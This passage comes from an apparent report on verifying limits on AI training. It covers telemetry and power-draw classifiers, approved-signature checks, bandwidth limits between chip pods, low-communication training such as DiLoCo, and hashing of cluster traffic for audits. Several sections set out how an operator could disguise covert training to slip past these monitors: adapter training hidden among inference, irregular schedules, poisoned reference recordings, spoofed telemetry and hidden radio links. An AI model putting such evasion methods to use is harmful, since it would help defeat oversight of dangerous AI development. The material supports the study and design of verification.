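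Unchanged weights on the monitored chips would not fully rule out training, since someone could send the gradients elsewhere and use them to update another copy of the model. For R1, however, one full set of gradients takes up 1.34 TB, far more than most research results. A verifier would therefore want to confirm both that the weights stayed the same and that no such volume of data left the cluster.

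| Permitted job | Signal of training that it imitates | Signal that still separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Large offline batches | High, steady power, perhaps with a regular pulse | No optimizer update and no gradient exchange |
| Prefill and decode on separate machines | Heavy traffic between groups of chips | One-way traffic in proportion to the prompts |
| Experts spread over many chips | Heavy traffic within a large group | No training state in memory and no gradients between copies |
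| Loading a model | A burst of traffic and new weights in memory | A brief one-way transfer of weights that match an approved file |
| Image and video generation | High arithmetic intensity | Little traffic between machines and constant weights |
| Scientific simulation | Computation alternating with synchronized exchanges | No AI model in memory, and results that a rerun can reproduce |
| Filler computation | High, steady power | A known program with almost no network traffic |
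| Gradient-based research | Backward passes and stored intermediate results | Constant weights and no large export of gradients |

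## Classifying jobs from chip readings and power draw

A verifier who watches thousands of chips needs software to judge what each one is doing. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort recordings into categories such as training and inference. The recordings can come from telemetry, which is data such as power and temperature that the chip reports about itself, or from an external sensor that the verifier attaches. In both cases, the classifier has to distinguish training from permitted jobs that resemble it, even when operators disguise the training.

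### From readings to a verdict

In a test published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings from each chip once a second: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory were, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. Collecting these readings does not slow the chip, and they contain no weights, training data or code.

A single reading is of little use, since a chip at full power could be training or processing prompts. Rahman and Tajdari therefore divided the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and summarized each window with 166 numbers called features. One feature is the standard deviation, which can distinguish chips with the same average power. A chip that repeatedly draws 700 watts for four seconds and then 300 watts for one second averages 620 watts, with a standard deviation of 160 watts. A chip running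 steadily at 620 watts has a standard deviation of zero. Another feature, autocorrelation, compares the series of readings with a delayed copy of itself. A high value at some delay is a sign of a repeating cycle. In a long recording of the first chip, the autocorrelation is −0.25 at a delay of one second and 1, the maximum, at a delay of five seconds, the length of the cycle.

The features then go into a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the standard deviation exceeds a tenth of the average, and estimates how likely the window is to be training. The forest averages these estimates. For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari propose two forests in sequence, one to separate AI from other work and one to separate training from inference. The second forest ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so an operator cannot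 disguise training as inference just by matching the levels of a chip that is running inference.

The last step is to choose a threshold. The verifier flags every window with an estimate above it, so lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 will catch more training but also flag more permitted jobs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which would want to avoid disturbing its customers.

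Rahman and Tajdari tested the method on 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 chip-hours, on nine types of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop card to the B200. The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It missed 1.1 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training. All windows from a run were kept together, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had learned from. But nearly all the runs went into this test, including those with disguised training, so the classifier could learn each disguise from other runs that used it. The 98.2 percent figure therefore measures accuracy on kinds of jobs and disguises the classifier had already seen.

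A classifier trained on eight types of chip was more than 99 percent accurate on the ninth, whichever type was left out, but one trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data-center chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, though perhaps not from every type an operator owns.

More detailed readings exist, but collecting them can slow the job being monitored. WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, reads 24 of the chip's internal performance counters to identify which family of inference job is running. Rahman and Tajdari give its accuracy as 87 to 93 percent and the slowdown from reading the counters as 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. A slowdown of that size rules out continuous monitoring. WAVE's accuracy is not comparable with figures for telling training from inference,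 because WAVE tells one kind of inference job from another.

### Unfamiliar disguises

Rahman and Tajdari also took the operator's side. Over five rounds, they designed disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it on examples of them, ending with 20 types of disguise. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a type, it detected that type every time. To estimate how well it would detect a new type, they retrained it without one of the types and tested it on that type.

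| Class of disguise | Types tested | Detected after learning only from ordinary jobs | Detected as a new type, after learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
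| Spreading training over several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with access to the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on data from honest operators is close to useless against some disguises, but training it on other disguises helps a great deal. With that training, it detected a new type of disguise 95.2 percent of the time on average over the 18 types designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2 percent over all 20. These averages give every type equal weight, but an operator who intends to cheat would look for the type with the lowest detection rate. The lowest was 43 percent, for a disguise that combined access to the classifier with training only an adapter, a small set of added weights. An operator might not need that access, because one of the simpler disguises, which only changed how heavily the chip was used, was detected just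 59 percent of the time when it was new.

The results for several chips look better for the verifier, because large training runs cannot fit on one chip and communication between chips leaves further traces. But these tests used at most eight chips in one machine. Rahman and Tajdari did not test clusters of many machines, services with many simultaneous users, chips from other manufacturers, or operators who write their own low-level chip software. Of their 1,404 runs, 421 were disguised, which is a lot for a first study, but a state could secretly try many more before choosing its method.

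A more basic weakness of telemetry is that a state could forge it, because the readings pass through software that the operator controls. They are evidence only if the hardware protects them from forgery, and Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on this protection.

### Measuring from outside the chip

An external meter avoids this dependence and can also detect activity that the chip does not report. Rahman and Tajdari connected a smart plug to one of their desktop computers and compared the plug's readings with the chip's. For ordinary jobs, the whole computer used 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. For several of the disguises, the difference was 180 to 230 watts because they gave the computer's main processor a lot of extra work.

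Gargiulo and Kulp's study of September 2026 used only an external sensor, the current probe on an H200 described earlier. The probe took ten million readings a second, and they made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary jobs and 680 of disguised training. Their 97 percent accuracy is for ordinary recordings of language models that the classifier had not been trained on. A slower sensor may be enough, since accuracy was still nearly 95 percent when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second. Most of the useful signal lies at low frequencies.

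The researchers tried four ways of disguising training. When the classifier had learned from ordinary jobs and three of the disguises, it detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time for all but one disguise. The exception was again adapter training mixed with a large amount of inference, for which they report detection rates of 48 to 88 percent across the 17 language models. The classifier summarizes the whole five-second recording, but the optimizer update took up only about one percent of it in this disguise.

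Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update directly. It finds the lowest 20-millisecond average of the current and compares it with the median for the recording:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest short average ÷ median)

The depth is close to zero when the current stays level. In recordings of the hardest disguise it was typically about 0.68, meaning the current briefly fell to roughly a third of its usual level. Because a chip that goes idle also produces a dip, the rule checks the dip's frequencies too. With this addition, detection of the fourth disguise rose to between 98 and 100 percent. The cutoff was chosen so that the rule would raise no false alarms on the ordinary recordings used to set it, but the rule did add false alarms on recordings held back from that choice.

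The inference recordings contain only passes over prompts, so the classifier was not tested on the mixture of prefill and decode that is normal on a busy chip. All the results also come from one chip.

Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent in the four language models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report figures. At 69 percent, a run would take a little over three times as long. That is a heavy burden for a company, but far below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted. With training slowed by 69 percent, the 100,000-chip data center in the first table would reach the draft treaty's Strict Threshold in about nine hours instead of 2.8.

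A probe on every chip would also require access to the inside of every machine. Facility meters are easier to install and protect. The detector from Kimpson and colleagues tracks training's pulse in their readings. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then searches for the strongest path through the frames, penalizing every jump in frequency. In simulations where training was not disguised, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of one percent per recording, as long as the meter took at least two readings a second. A simpler test that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady pulse but only 23 percent when the pulse wandered by 0.4 hertz.

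Of eight simulated disguises, only an extremely irregular training schedule defeated the detector on five-minute recordings, hiding up to 73 percent of them. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small training experiments, this irregularity required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. Nobody has repeated the test on power measurements from a real data center.

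A verifier who can trust neither the host computer nor the chip, and cannot attach a sensor, might still set the chip tasks and time the answers. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe four kinds of task:

- A search puzzle makes the chip try inputs at random until one produces a small enough result. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chip needs a million tries on average, which it can make in parallel.
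- A delay puzzle consists of steps that the chip must carry out in order, so extra processing units do not shorten it.
- A matrix multiplication occupies the specialized circuits that do most AI arithmetic.
- A memory test measures whether data is in the chip's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

Each task contains fresh random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answers beforehand. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as rough indicators of use, not proof. For a moratorium, they could help show that a chip declared idle is idle. They are less helpful on a chip that is serving users, because permitted inference can delay an answer just as training would.

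### Matching jobs to approved signatures

The classifiers described so far need examples of training and, to work well, examples of disguised training too. Scher and Thiergart proposed an alternative that needs neither. The verifier gets temporary access to the operator's chips, runs each approved job, and records its signature, such as its pattern of power draw. Later, the verifier flags any activity that departs too far from the recorded signatures. An operator who wants to hide training must make it look like one of the approved jobs, which should be harder than just making it look unlike training. Baker and colleagues suggested a variant in which the verifier records the signatures on its own chips, but this requires the signatures to carry over to the operator's hardware.

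Scher and Thiergart left open, among other questions, how stable signatures are and how finely an agreement would have to define each job. Kimpson measured some of these on the single H200 and small language model described earlier. His check uses an isolation forest, which divides recordings by random cuts in the values of their features. Unusual recordings tend to end up alone after a few cuts, so they receive high scores. He built the forest from decode, prefill and idle periods, then set the threshold so that 95 percent of a separate set of recordings of permitted work scored below it.

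With a complete set of permitted jobs, the check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows containing training, including training under five classes of disguise. Kimpson also ran the check continuously, raising an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, half of them within three seconds. But he did not adapt the disguises to the check, and he left out adapter training mixed with inference, the hardest case in both earlier studies.

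Signatures drifted from day to day. Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of one decode run, and it flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent from the rest of the same run. The larger reference in his main test, recorded over several sessions, flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows on the test day. He did not examine how many sessions a site would need if it served dozens of models under changing demand.

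An operator also has more reason to corrupt the reference than any other part of the system. If training runs while the verifier records supposedly permitted work, the check can come to accept training as normal. In Kimpson's experiments, one kind of disguised training was completely hidden when it made up about five percent of the recordings that set the threshold, and permitted work raised no alarms. An honest mistake had a similar effect. When he built the forest without idle periods but included them in the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the check missed all 188 periods of hidden training.

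A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be broken. Kimpson recommends testing it periodically with known training. The monitor with the misplaced idle periods flagged only 0.17 percent of undisguised training, so one such test would have revealed the fault. But a monitor with a slightly corrupted reference still flagged nearly all undisguised training and missed disguised training. The test therefore has to include training that closely resembles the permitted work, and inspectors have to control what runs while they record the reference.

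### Whether training's extra energy must show

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical constraints help classifiers tell training from inference. Training needs about three times as much computation per token as inference, so it also uses about three times as much energy per token. They argue that an operator can spread that energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid it.

The argument holds when the number of tokens is known, but a power meter doesn't measure that number. The same total energy could come from training on some number of tokens or from serving three times as many, as with R1's operation count earlier. The chip also doesn't have to draw three times as much power during training, because it can draw the same power for three times as long.

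The verifier would therefore need a token count it could check independently, perhaps from recorded network traffic. Even then, measurement error could conceal a small amount of training. A training token uses three times the energy of an inference token, so if one token in a hundred is for training, total energy rises by only two percent.

The energy per operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured matrix multiplications on an A100 chip. Switching the number format, for example from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, changed the energy per operation by a factor of up to 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a further factor of 1.88, since numbers that flip more of the chip's switches from one operation to the next use more energy. An outside meter cannot detect either effect, and the effect of format alone can be larger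 than training's factor of three.

Suppose the verifier at least knows that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues found that a 16-bit operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the declared operations used 1.10 picojoules each but the verifier has to allow for 2.19, the remaining 1.09 picojoules per operation could go to hidden work. An 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51 picojoules, so that is enough for about two hidden operations per declared one.

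Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the meter readings could be consistent with hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because 8-bit arithmetic runs faster than the declared format. This worst case combines the measurements most favorable to the operator, and the operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which useful training could not do throughout. When they constructed an actual schedule with matching energy use, it hid at least 41 percent.

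The uncertainty shrinks greatly if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions and measure the energy it should have taken. In the most restricted case, the most computation that could be hidden fell to 5.9 percent of capacity, which for a cluster of 10,000 chips would still equal the output of 590. Energy measurements are therefore most useful for checking a detailed declaration, and they cannot identify training without one.

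### False alarms on 10,000 honest chips

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 867 of the 1,404 runs were training runs, but at a compliant site every flag would be false. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, running their classifier on one 30-second window from each of 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 306 false flags. Running it on all 2,880 windows in a day would produce about 88 false flags per chip and about 880,000 across the cluster.

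The rate also determines how likely a flag is to be correct. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 of the others. Only about one flag in four would be correct, even though the classifier makes few mistakes on either group.

A stricter threshold would produce fewer false flags but miss more training. Cutting the false flags from 306 to three would require a rate of 0.03 percent, and the study is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if a new threshold flagged none of the study's 537 runs without training, and each run counted as an independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, or roughly 60 chips. The runs also come from fewer than 60 distinct jobs, a narrow sample of what a large data center does.

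Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several flags before acting. Kimpson's rule requires three flags in five windows, and how much it helps depends heavily on whether errors in successive windows are independent. The table applies the 3.06 percent rate to 10,000 honest chips under two extreme assumptions.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chips in alarm if errors are independent | Chips in alarm if an error lasts as long as the job |
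|---|---|---|
| One flagged window | 306 | 306 |
| Three of five windows flagged | About 3 | 306 |
| Five of five windows flagged | Fewer than 0.001 | 306 |

Errors will not be independent in practice, partly because the windows overlap. Rahman and Tajdari started a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so neighboring windows share half their readings. Kimpson started a five-second window every second, so five successive windows cover only nine seconds of activity.

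Using separate windows would not solve the problem, because a job usually continues from one window to the next. A batch job that looks like training now will probably look like training a minute later, for the same reason. Adding more windows would not have corrected the classifier that labeled all of Kimpson's prefill as training.

Other errors cluster at particular times. Across five decode runs, Kimpson's check flagged five windows out of 850, and each was the first window of its run. The check flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and nine percent on the next. Errors can also occur on many chips at once. If 320 chips serve one model together and a software update changes their rhythm, all 320 may trigger alarms.

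This dependence affects missed detections too, because a disguise that evades a classifier in one recording may evade it all day. If a classifier catches a disguise in 48 percent of recordings, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about one in 700 only if the errors are independent.

A verifier can avoid the assumption by measuring false alarms over long periods of honest work, but there is still little evidence of this kind. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 alarms a day, although many might share a cause. Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle. The monitor observed decode for less than half an hour and raised no alarms in that time, a result statistically compatible with a decode alarm rate as high as 6.3 per chip per hour.

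A single meter for the whole site produces fewer alarms because it makes fewer decisions. At a false-alarm rate of one percent per five-minute recording, the detector from Kimpson and colleagues would raise about three false alarms a day. Their day-long test caught at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs, with a reported false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, or about one false alarm in a thousand days if each run lasts a day. But that rate applies to their simulated inference. At a site that runs regular batch jobs, inspectors may need other evidence, such as traffic between chips, to explain the alarms.

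## Limiting network traffic between groups of chips

A verifier can also limit the traffic between chips, so that a large training run would take too long to be worth attempting. The operator divides the cluster into pods, which are small groups of chips joined by fast links, and removes or throttles the links between pods, leaving enough capacity for prompts and replies. Each pod can still serve users, but pods that train one model together have to send their gradients over the slow links. The verifier checks compliance by inspecting cables and counting bytes, without seeing any prompts, code or weights.

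The idea comes from a 2024 paper for the research institute RAND, in which Kulp and colleagues looked for technical features that could exempt AI chips from American export controls. One was the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in data centers by using network equipment to impose the restriction. A switch gives each pod either a normal connection of about 400 gigabits per second or a slow one of about one megabit per second, and inspectors and security cameras confirm that the switch stays in the slow position. Operators can remove the switches if the rules change, but a state that abandons the agreement can remove them just as easily.

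### Choosing the limit

Large data centers usually connect their AI machines through two networks. The backend network carries gradients during training and sometimes KV caches during inference, while the frontend network carries prompts and replies and loads models from storage. Inspectors could easily confirm that an operator had removed the backend cables, but the verifier also has to limit the frontend network because it can carry gradients too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained without difficulty across two machines connected only by ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet. At full speed, such a connection would transfer R1's 1.34 TB of gradients in under two minutes.

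The table shows how long one exchange of R1's gradients would take under several limits, if each pod holds one copy of the model and can send and receive at the same time. V3's training steps took 19.9 seconds without such a limit.

| Limit per pod in each direction | Origin | Time for one exchange | Multiple of a 19.9-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 MB/s | Scher and Thiergart | 124 days | 540,000 |
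| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 15.5 days | 67,000 |
| 10 MB/s | Intermediate value for comparison | 37 hours | 6,700 |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | 3 hours | 540 |

Scher and Thiergart derived their limit from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained it in steps of about 6.2 seconds, mostly with 128 H100s for each copy of the model. Its gradients take up about 810 GB, so each copy had to send 131 GB per second. For inference, they estimated that a pod of 128 chips would need at most 85 KB per second. They assumed that a determined developer could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, reducing training traffic to 13.1 MB per second. A limit of 0.125 MB per second would slow even this training by a factor of about 100.

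That limit leaves little room for inference, and image generation exceeded it in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests. Their own limit of 1 MB per second would be too low for the 72 chips in their R1 estimate, which would need 1.4 MB per second for text alone. They expect the verifier to start with a default limit and negotiate a higher one if the operator can show that its inference needs it.

Lucid Computing's limit allows about 1,800 times as much traffic per chip as Scher and Thiergart's, to make room for prompts with many images, for encryption and for faster chips. An operator could use any of that extra capacity for training.

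Loading a model still requires an exception to the traffic limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours. The exception would have to cover only approved incoming files, since otherwise pods could use it to exchange gradients.

### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this mechanism in July 2026 on two machines with two A100s each. They measured traffic of 2 to 3 GB per second for training and about 10 KB per second for text inference, reading the network counters every 15 seconds and averaging the results over five minutes.

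Another test used a form of training that needs less communication. Two machines each trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps before exchanging their changes. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than 10 TB to roughly 100 GB. The exchanges still appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, and an alarm set at 1 MB per second detected them. Spreading the same traffic evenly would probably not have hidden it. At 2 GB per second, the ordinary run would have taken about 83 minutes to send 10 TB. Sending 100 GB over the same period averages 20 MB per second, which is still above the alarm threshold.

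The test was far smaller than any commercial service, and its inference did not include KV-cache traffic. It also left out adapter training and reinforcement learning, which may both send much less data between machines than ordinary training.

The prototype has the same main weakness as chip telemetry, because its monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also watched only one network connection on each machine. Because a short burst could fall between two readings, Sarbakysh and Moskvin added an alarm for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour. Separate equipment that enforces a hard limit would not depend on the readings. They cite a parallel prototype by the engineering company Amodo Design, which limited traffic with network cards that have their own processors.

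Even a secure limiter controls only the connections it is attached to. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 megabits per second, could let a pod join a training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing also proposes that inspectors open the machines to look for undeclared network parts. If the two sides do not trust each other's equipment, each could build its own limiter, and the operator could install both on the same cable. Traffic would then stay below the limit as long as either device worked.

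### Training with less communication

The low-communication test used DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. The copies of the model train separately for many steps and then combine their total weight changes, instead of combining gradients at every step.

Suppose two pods train the one-weight model on different examples, both starting from *w* = 2. After 100 steps, one has reached 2.9 and the other 2.7. They share the changes, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8. If they applied this average directly, both would continue from 2.8. DiLoCo instead treats the average as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer, which takes earlier changes into account and may move the weight somewhat further. Exchanging changes every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100.

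*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the final performance as comparable to ordinary training, but the interval between exchanges matters. In one test that Scher and Thiergart cite, a 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary training when its copies took 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still when they took 500.

DiLoCo's successors change when and how the copies communicate. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, replacing large bursts of traffic with smaller ones. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly, so they spend less time waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, uses a central program that combines whatever updates have arrived, so no copy has to wait for the others.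 This method matched ordinary training in tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

Google's method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, but it would still exceed the proposed limits. In the main experiments, each copy of the model exchanged one twenty-fourth of the model at every step. Doing the same with R1 would take about 2.8 GB per second, more than 20 times Lucid's limit, assuming two bytes per parameter and V3's step length.

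These methods have legitimate uses that could make training harder to separate from inference. Google's researchers wanted to keep training when chips fail and to use spare chips in distant locations. They simulated a daily cycle in which more chips became available for part of the time. When the number of copies rose from four to 16 in those periods, the run finished in 62 percent of the usual time. An inference cluster has similar spare capacity when its users are asleep. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) studies when DiLoCo exchanges can run on infrastructure that is also serving users.

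The largest published run of this kind, according to its developers in March 2026, used ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half of the draft treaty's Strict Threshold.

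The participants exchanged changes every 30 steps and compressed them heavily. Their method, SparseLoCo, divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed at full 32-bit precision. Each participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes can accumulate until they are large enough to send.

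Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. That seems too short, because their compression settings imply updates of about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to send at the stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second. The finished model was trained on about half as much text as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and scored higher on two of seven standard tests and lower on the other five. The researchers did not train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison, so the effect of the compression on performance at this size is unknown.

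### Whether a model's training state fits in one pod

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require each pod to hold a complete copy of the model and its training state. If pods can do this, network limits may be much less effective than the earlier table implies.

Covenant's compression would produce updates of about 27 GB for a model with a trillion parameters, and each would take 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. If each training step took ten seconds, 30 steps would take five minutes. A pod would then need 51 minutes to train and send its update, about ten times as long as the training alone. At Lucid's limit, the transfer would take less than four minutes. The whole process would take 1.7 times as long as the training alone if the pod waited for the transfer, but there could be no slowdown if the pod kept training in the meantime.

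These figures count only the data a pod sends, so they understate how much the limit would slow a cheating operator. In the Covenant run, every participant also downloaded the updates of all the others. With 20 pods and a limit of 10 MB per second, each pod would spend more than 14 hours receiving 19 updates, and training would be about 170 times slower. A server outside the pods could combine the updates before the pods download them. But pods select different changes to send, so the combined update would be larger than any single one unless the server compressed it again. A frontier run might also need thousands of pods, while Lidin and colleagues' results come from at most 20 participants.

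Lucid Computing claims that its design would slow covert training by a factor of at least 350, even though its limit is 125 MB per second rather than 10. The claim applies to a much larger model. Lucid's example pod has 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 13.5 TB of memory, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, and its hypothetical violator wants to train a model ten times that size. At eight bytes per parameter, the training state would take up 480 TB, so a single copy would need at least 36 pods, or 16 if it also used the slower memory beside the chips.

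Pods that share one copy of a model cannot train separately for hundreds of steps. They have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, as in pipeline parallelism. Lucid's estimate for 16 pods proceeds as follows:

- Without limits, training would process an average of 12,000 tokens per second for each pod.
- Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between pods once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, with about 32 KB of data each time. This comes to 11.5 GB per second per pod.
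- If the operator compresses the data to a quarter of its size, 2.9 GB per second remains, about 23 times the limit.
- Lucid's design also sends incoming data to a random pod, so only one delivery in 16 reaches a pod that can use it. The slowdown rises to about 370, which Lucid rounds down to 350.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion for a very deep model divided among 128 pods. Their limit would allow about 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the data a hundredfold. Llama's actual training processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

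Like Lucid's traffic estimates, these figures come from an AI research tool and nobody has tested them. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. By the tool's estimate, the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 140 if the operator achieved eightfold compression and used an unusually narrow model, which would have less data to pass between pods.

The difference between ten and 350 therefore depends mostly on the size of the forbidden model. By Lucid's figure of eight bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 8 TB and fit in one pod. Random delivery would hinder its training much less, because every pod needs the same combined update. Lucid acknowledges that its estimate does not cover models that fit in a single pod.

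This gap matters under the draft treaty. V3's training state takes up 8.7 TB, so a violator could train a model of that size inside one of Lucid's pods without exchanging gradients with other pods. At the training speed Lucid assumes, that pod would reach the Strict Threshold in about 40 days. Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s has just over 10 TB of memory and would take about three months to reach the threshold. Only the training data would have to enter the pod, and text is small enough to pass through Lucid's limit.

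Smaller pods would close much of the gap. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, and their 1.28 TB of memory is enough for R1's weights but far too little for its training state. However, larger pods serve big models more efficiently, which is why Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips. Parties to an agreement with a low threshold would have to accept slower inference or add another check inside each pod, such as regularly wiping its memory to erase any accumulated training.

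### Random routing and tools outside the pod

A chat service normally tries to send each new message in a conversation to a machine that already holds the conversation's KV cache. Under Lucid Computing's design, a router that both sides have approved would send every request to a random pod instead. Each router would serve at least 100 pods, and the pods could not contact one another directly. An operator trying to reach a particular pod would have at most a 1% chance with each request.

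The operator must not control which pods share a router. If all the pods behind one router held the same part of a model, any of them could use the data that arrived, and random routing would no longer add to the slowdown in training. Lucid estimates that the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25. It therefore proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, a violator would need about 30 to 70 hours to move its training state into the right pods.

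Random routing would greatly increase computation for AI agents, which repeatedly call tools such as web search and then continue with the results. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents, then makes 50 tool calls that each add 1,000 tokens. With the KV cache available, the chips would process 70,000 tokens in total. If every call went to a new pod that had to process the whole session again, the total would be about 2.3 million. Lucid's traffic limit allows for this repetition, but the operator's chips would still have to do the extra computation. Lucid says the effect on performance needs more research.

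Tools would have to run outside the pods, because a pod with its own internet connection could send out anything. When a model needs to search the web or run code, the pod would put a short structured request in its reply. Software outside the pod would carry out the request and return the result through the random router. Lucid expects developers to need only modest changes for text generation, embeddings and similar services. It expects much more disruption where engineers debug interactively or install software as they work, and where researchers write their own low-level chip code. Fine-tuning and direct access to databases would also have to move elsewhere.

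## Recording a cluster's traffic and rerunning a sample

A traffic limit controls how much data leaves a pod but not what the data contains, so a megabyte of compressed gradients counts the same as a megabyte of chatbot answers. To check the contents, a verifier needs a record of the traffic and a way to confirm that the declared jobs produced it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a gateway that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data center. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) includes such recording in a complete system of checks. The overview is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Cankaya asks readers to point out mistakes.

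### From the cable to the verdict

In outline, the procedure has six steps:

1. Network taps copy the data on every cable that connects the monitored chips to the outside, without altering it.
2. The taps divide the data into groups of packets and compute a hash of each group, which is a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
3. The prover stores the data itself, with a list of the jobs that produced each group.
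4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the data behind them, along with the model, software and settings it used.
5. Computers in an isolated audit room hash the supplied data again to confirm that it is what the taps recorded. They then rerun the jobs from their inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.
6. If the outputs match, software in the room checks whether the jobs were permitted, for instance whether the model is on an approved list. Only a brief verdict leaves the room.

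The groups need not line up with jobs. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 packets. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second, so the prover must provide both prompts to explain it.

A prover that cannot supply data matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different output, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate. The overview leaves the investigation procedure to negotiators.

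SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so the prover can't substitute a false record after the verifier has received the hash. There is also no known way to recover an input from its hash, so the verifier can hold millions of hashes without learning what users wrote.

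The verifier could still guess the text behind a hash. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible token and find the match. Longer passages are harder to guess, but a specialized chip can compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, that is enough to try about half of all plausible seven-token passages (1,000⁷ = 10²¹). Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

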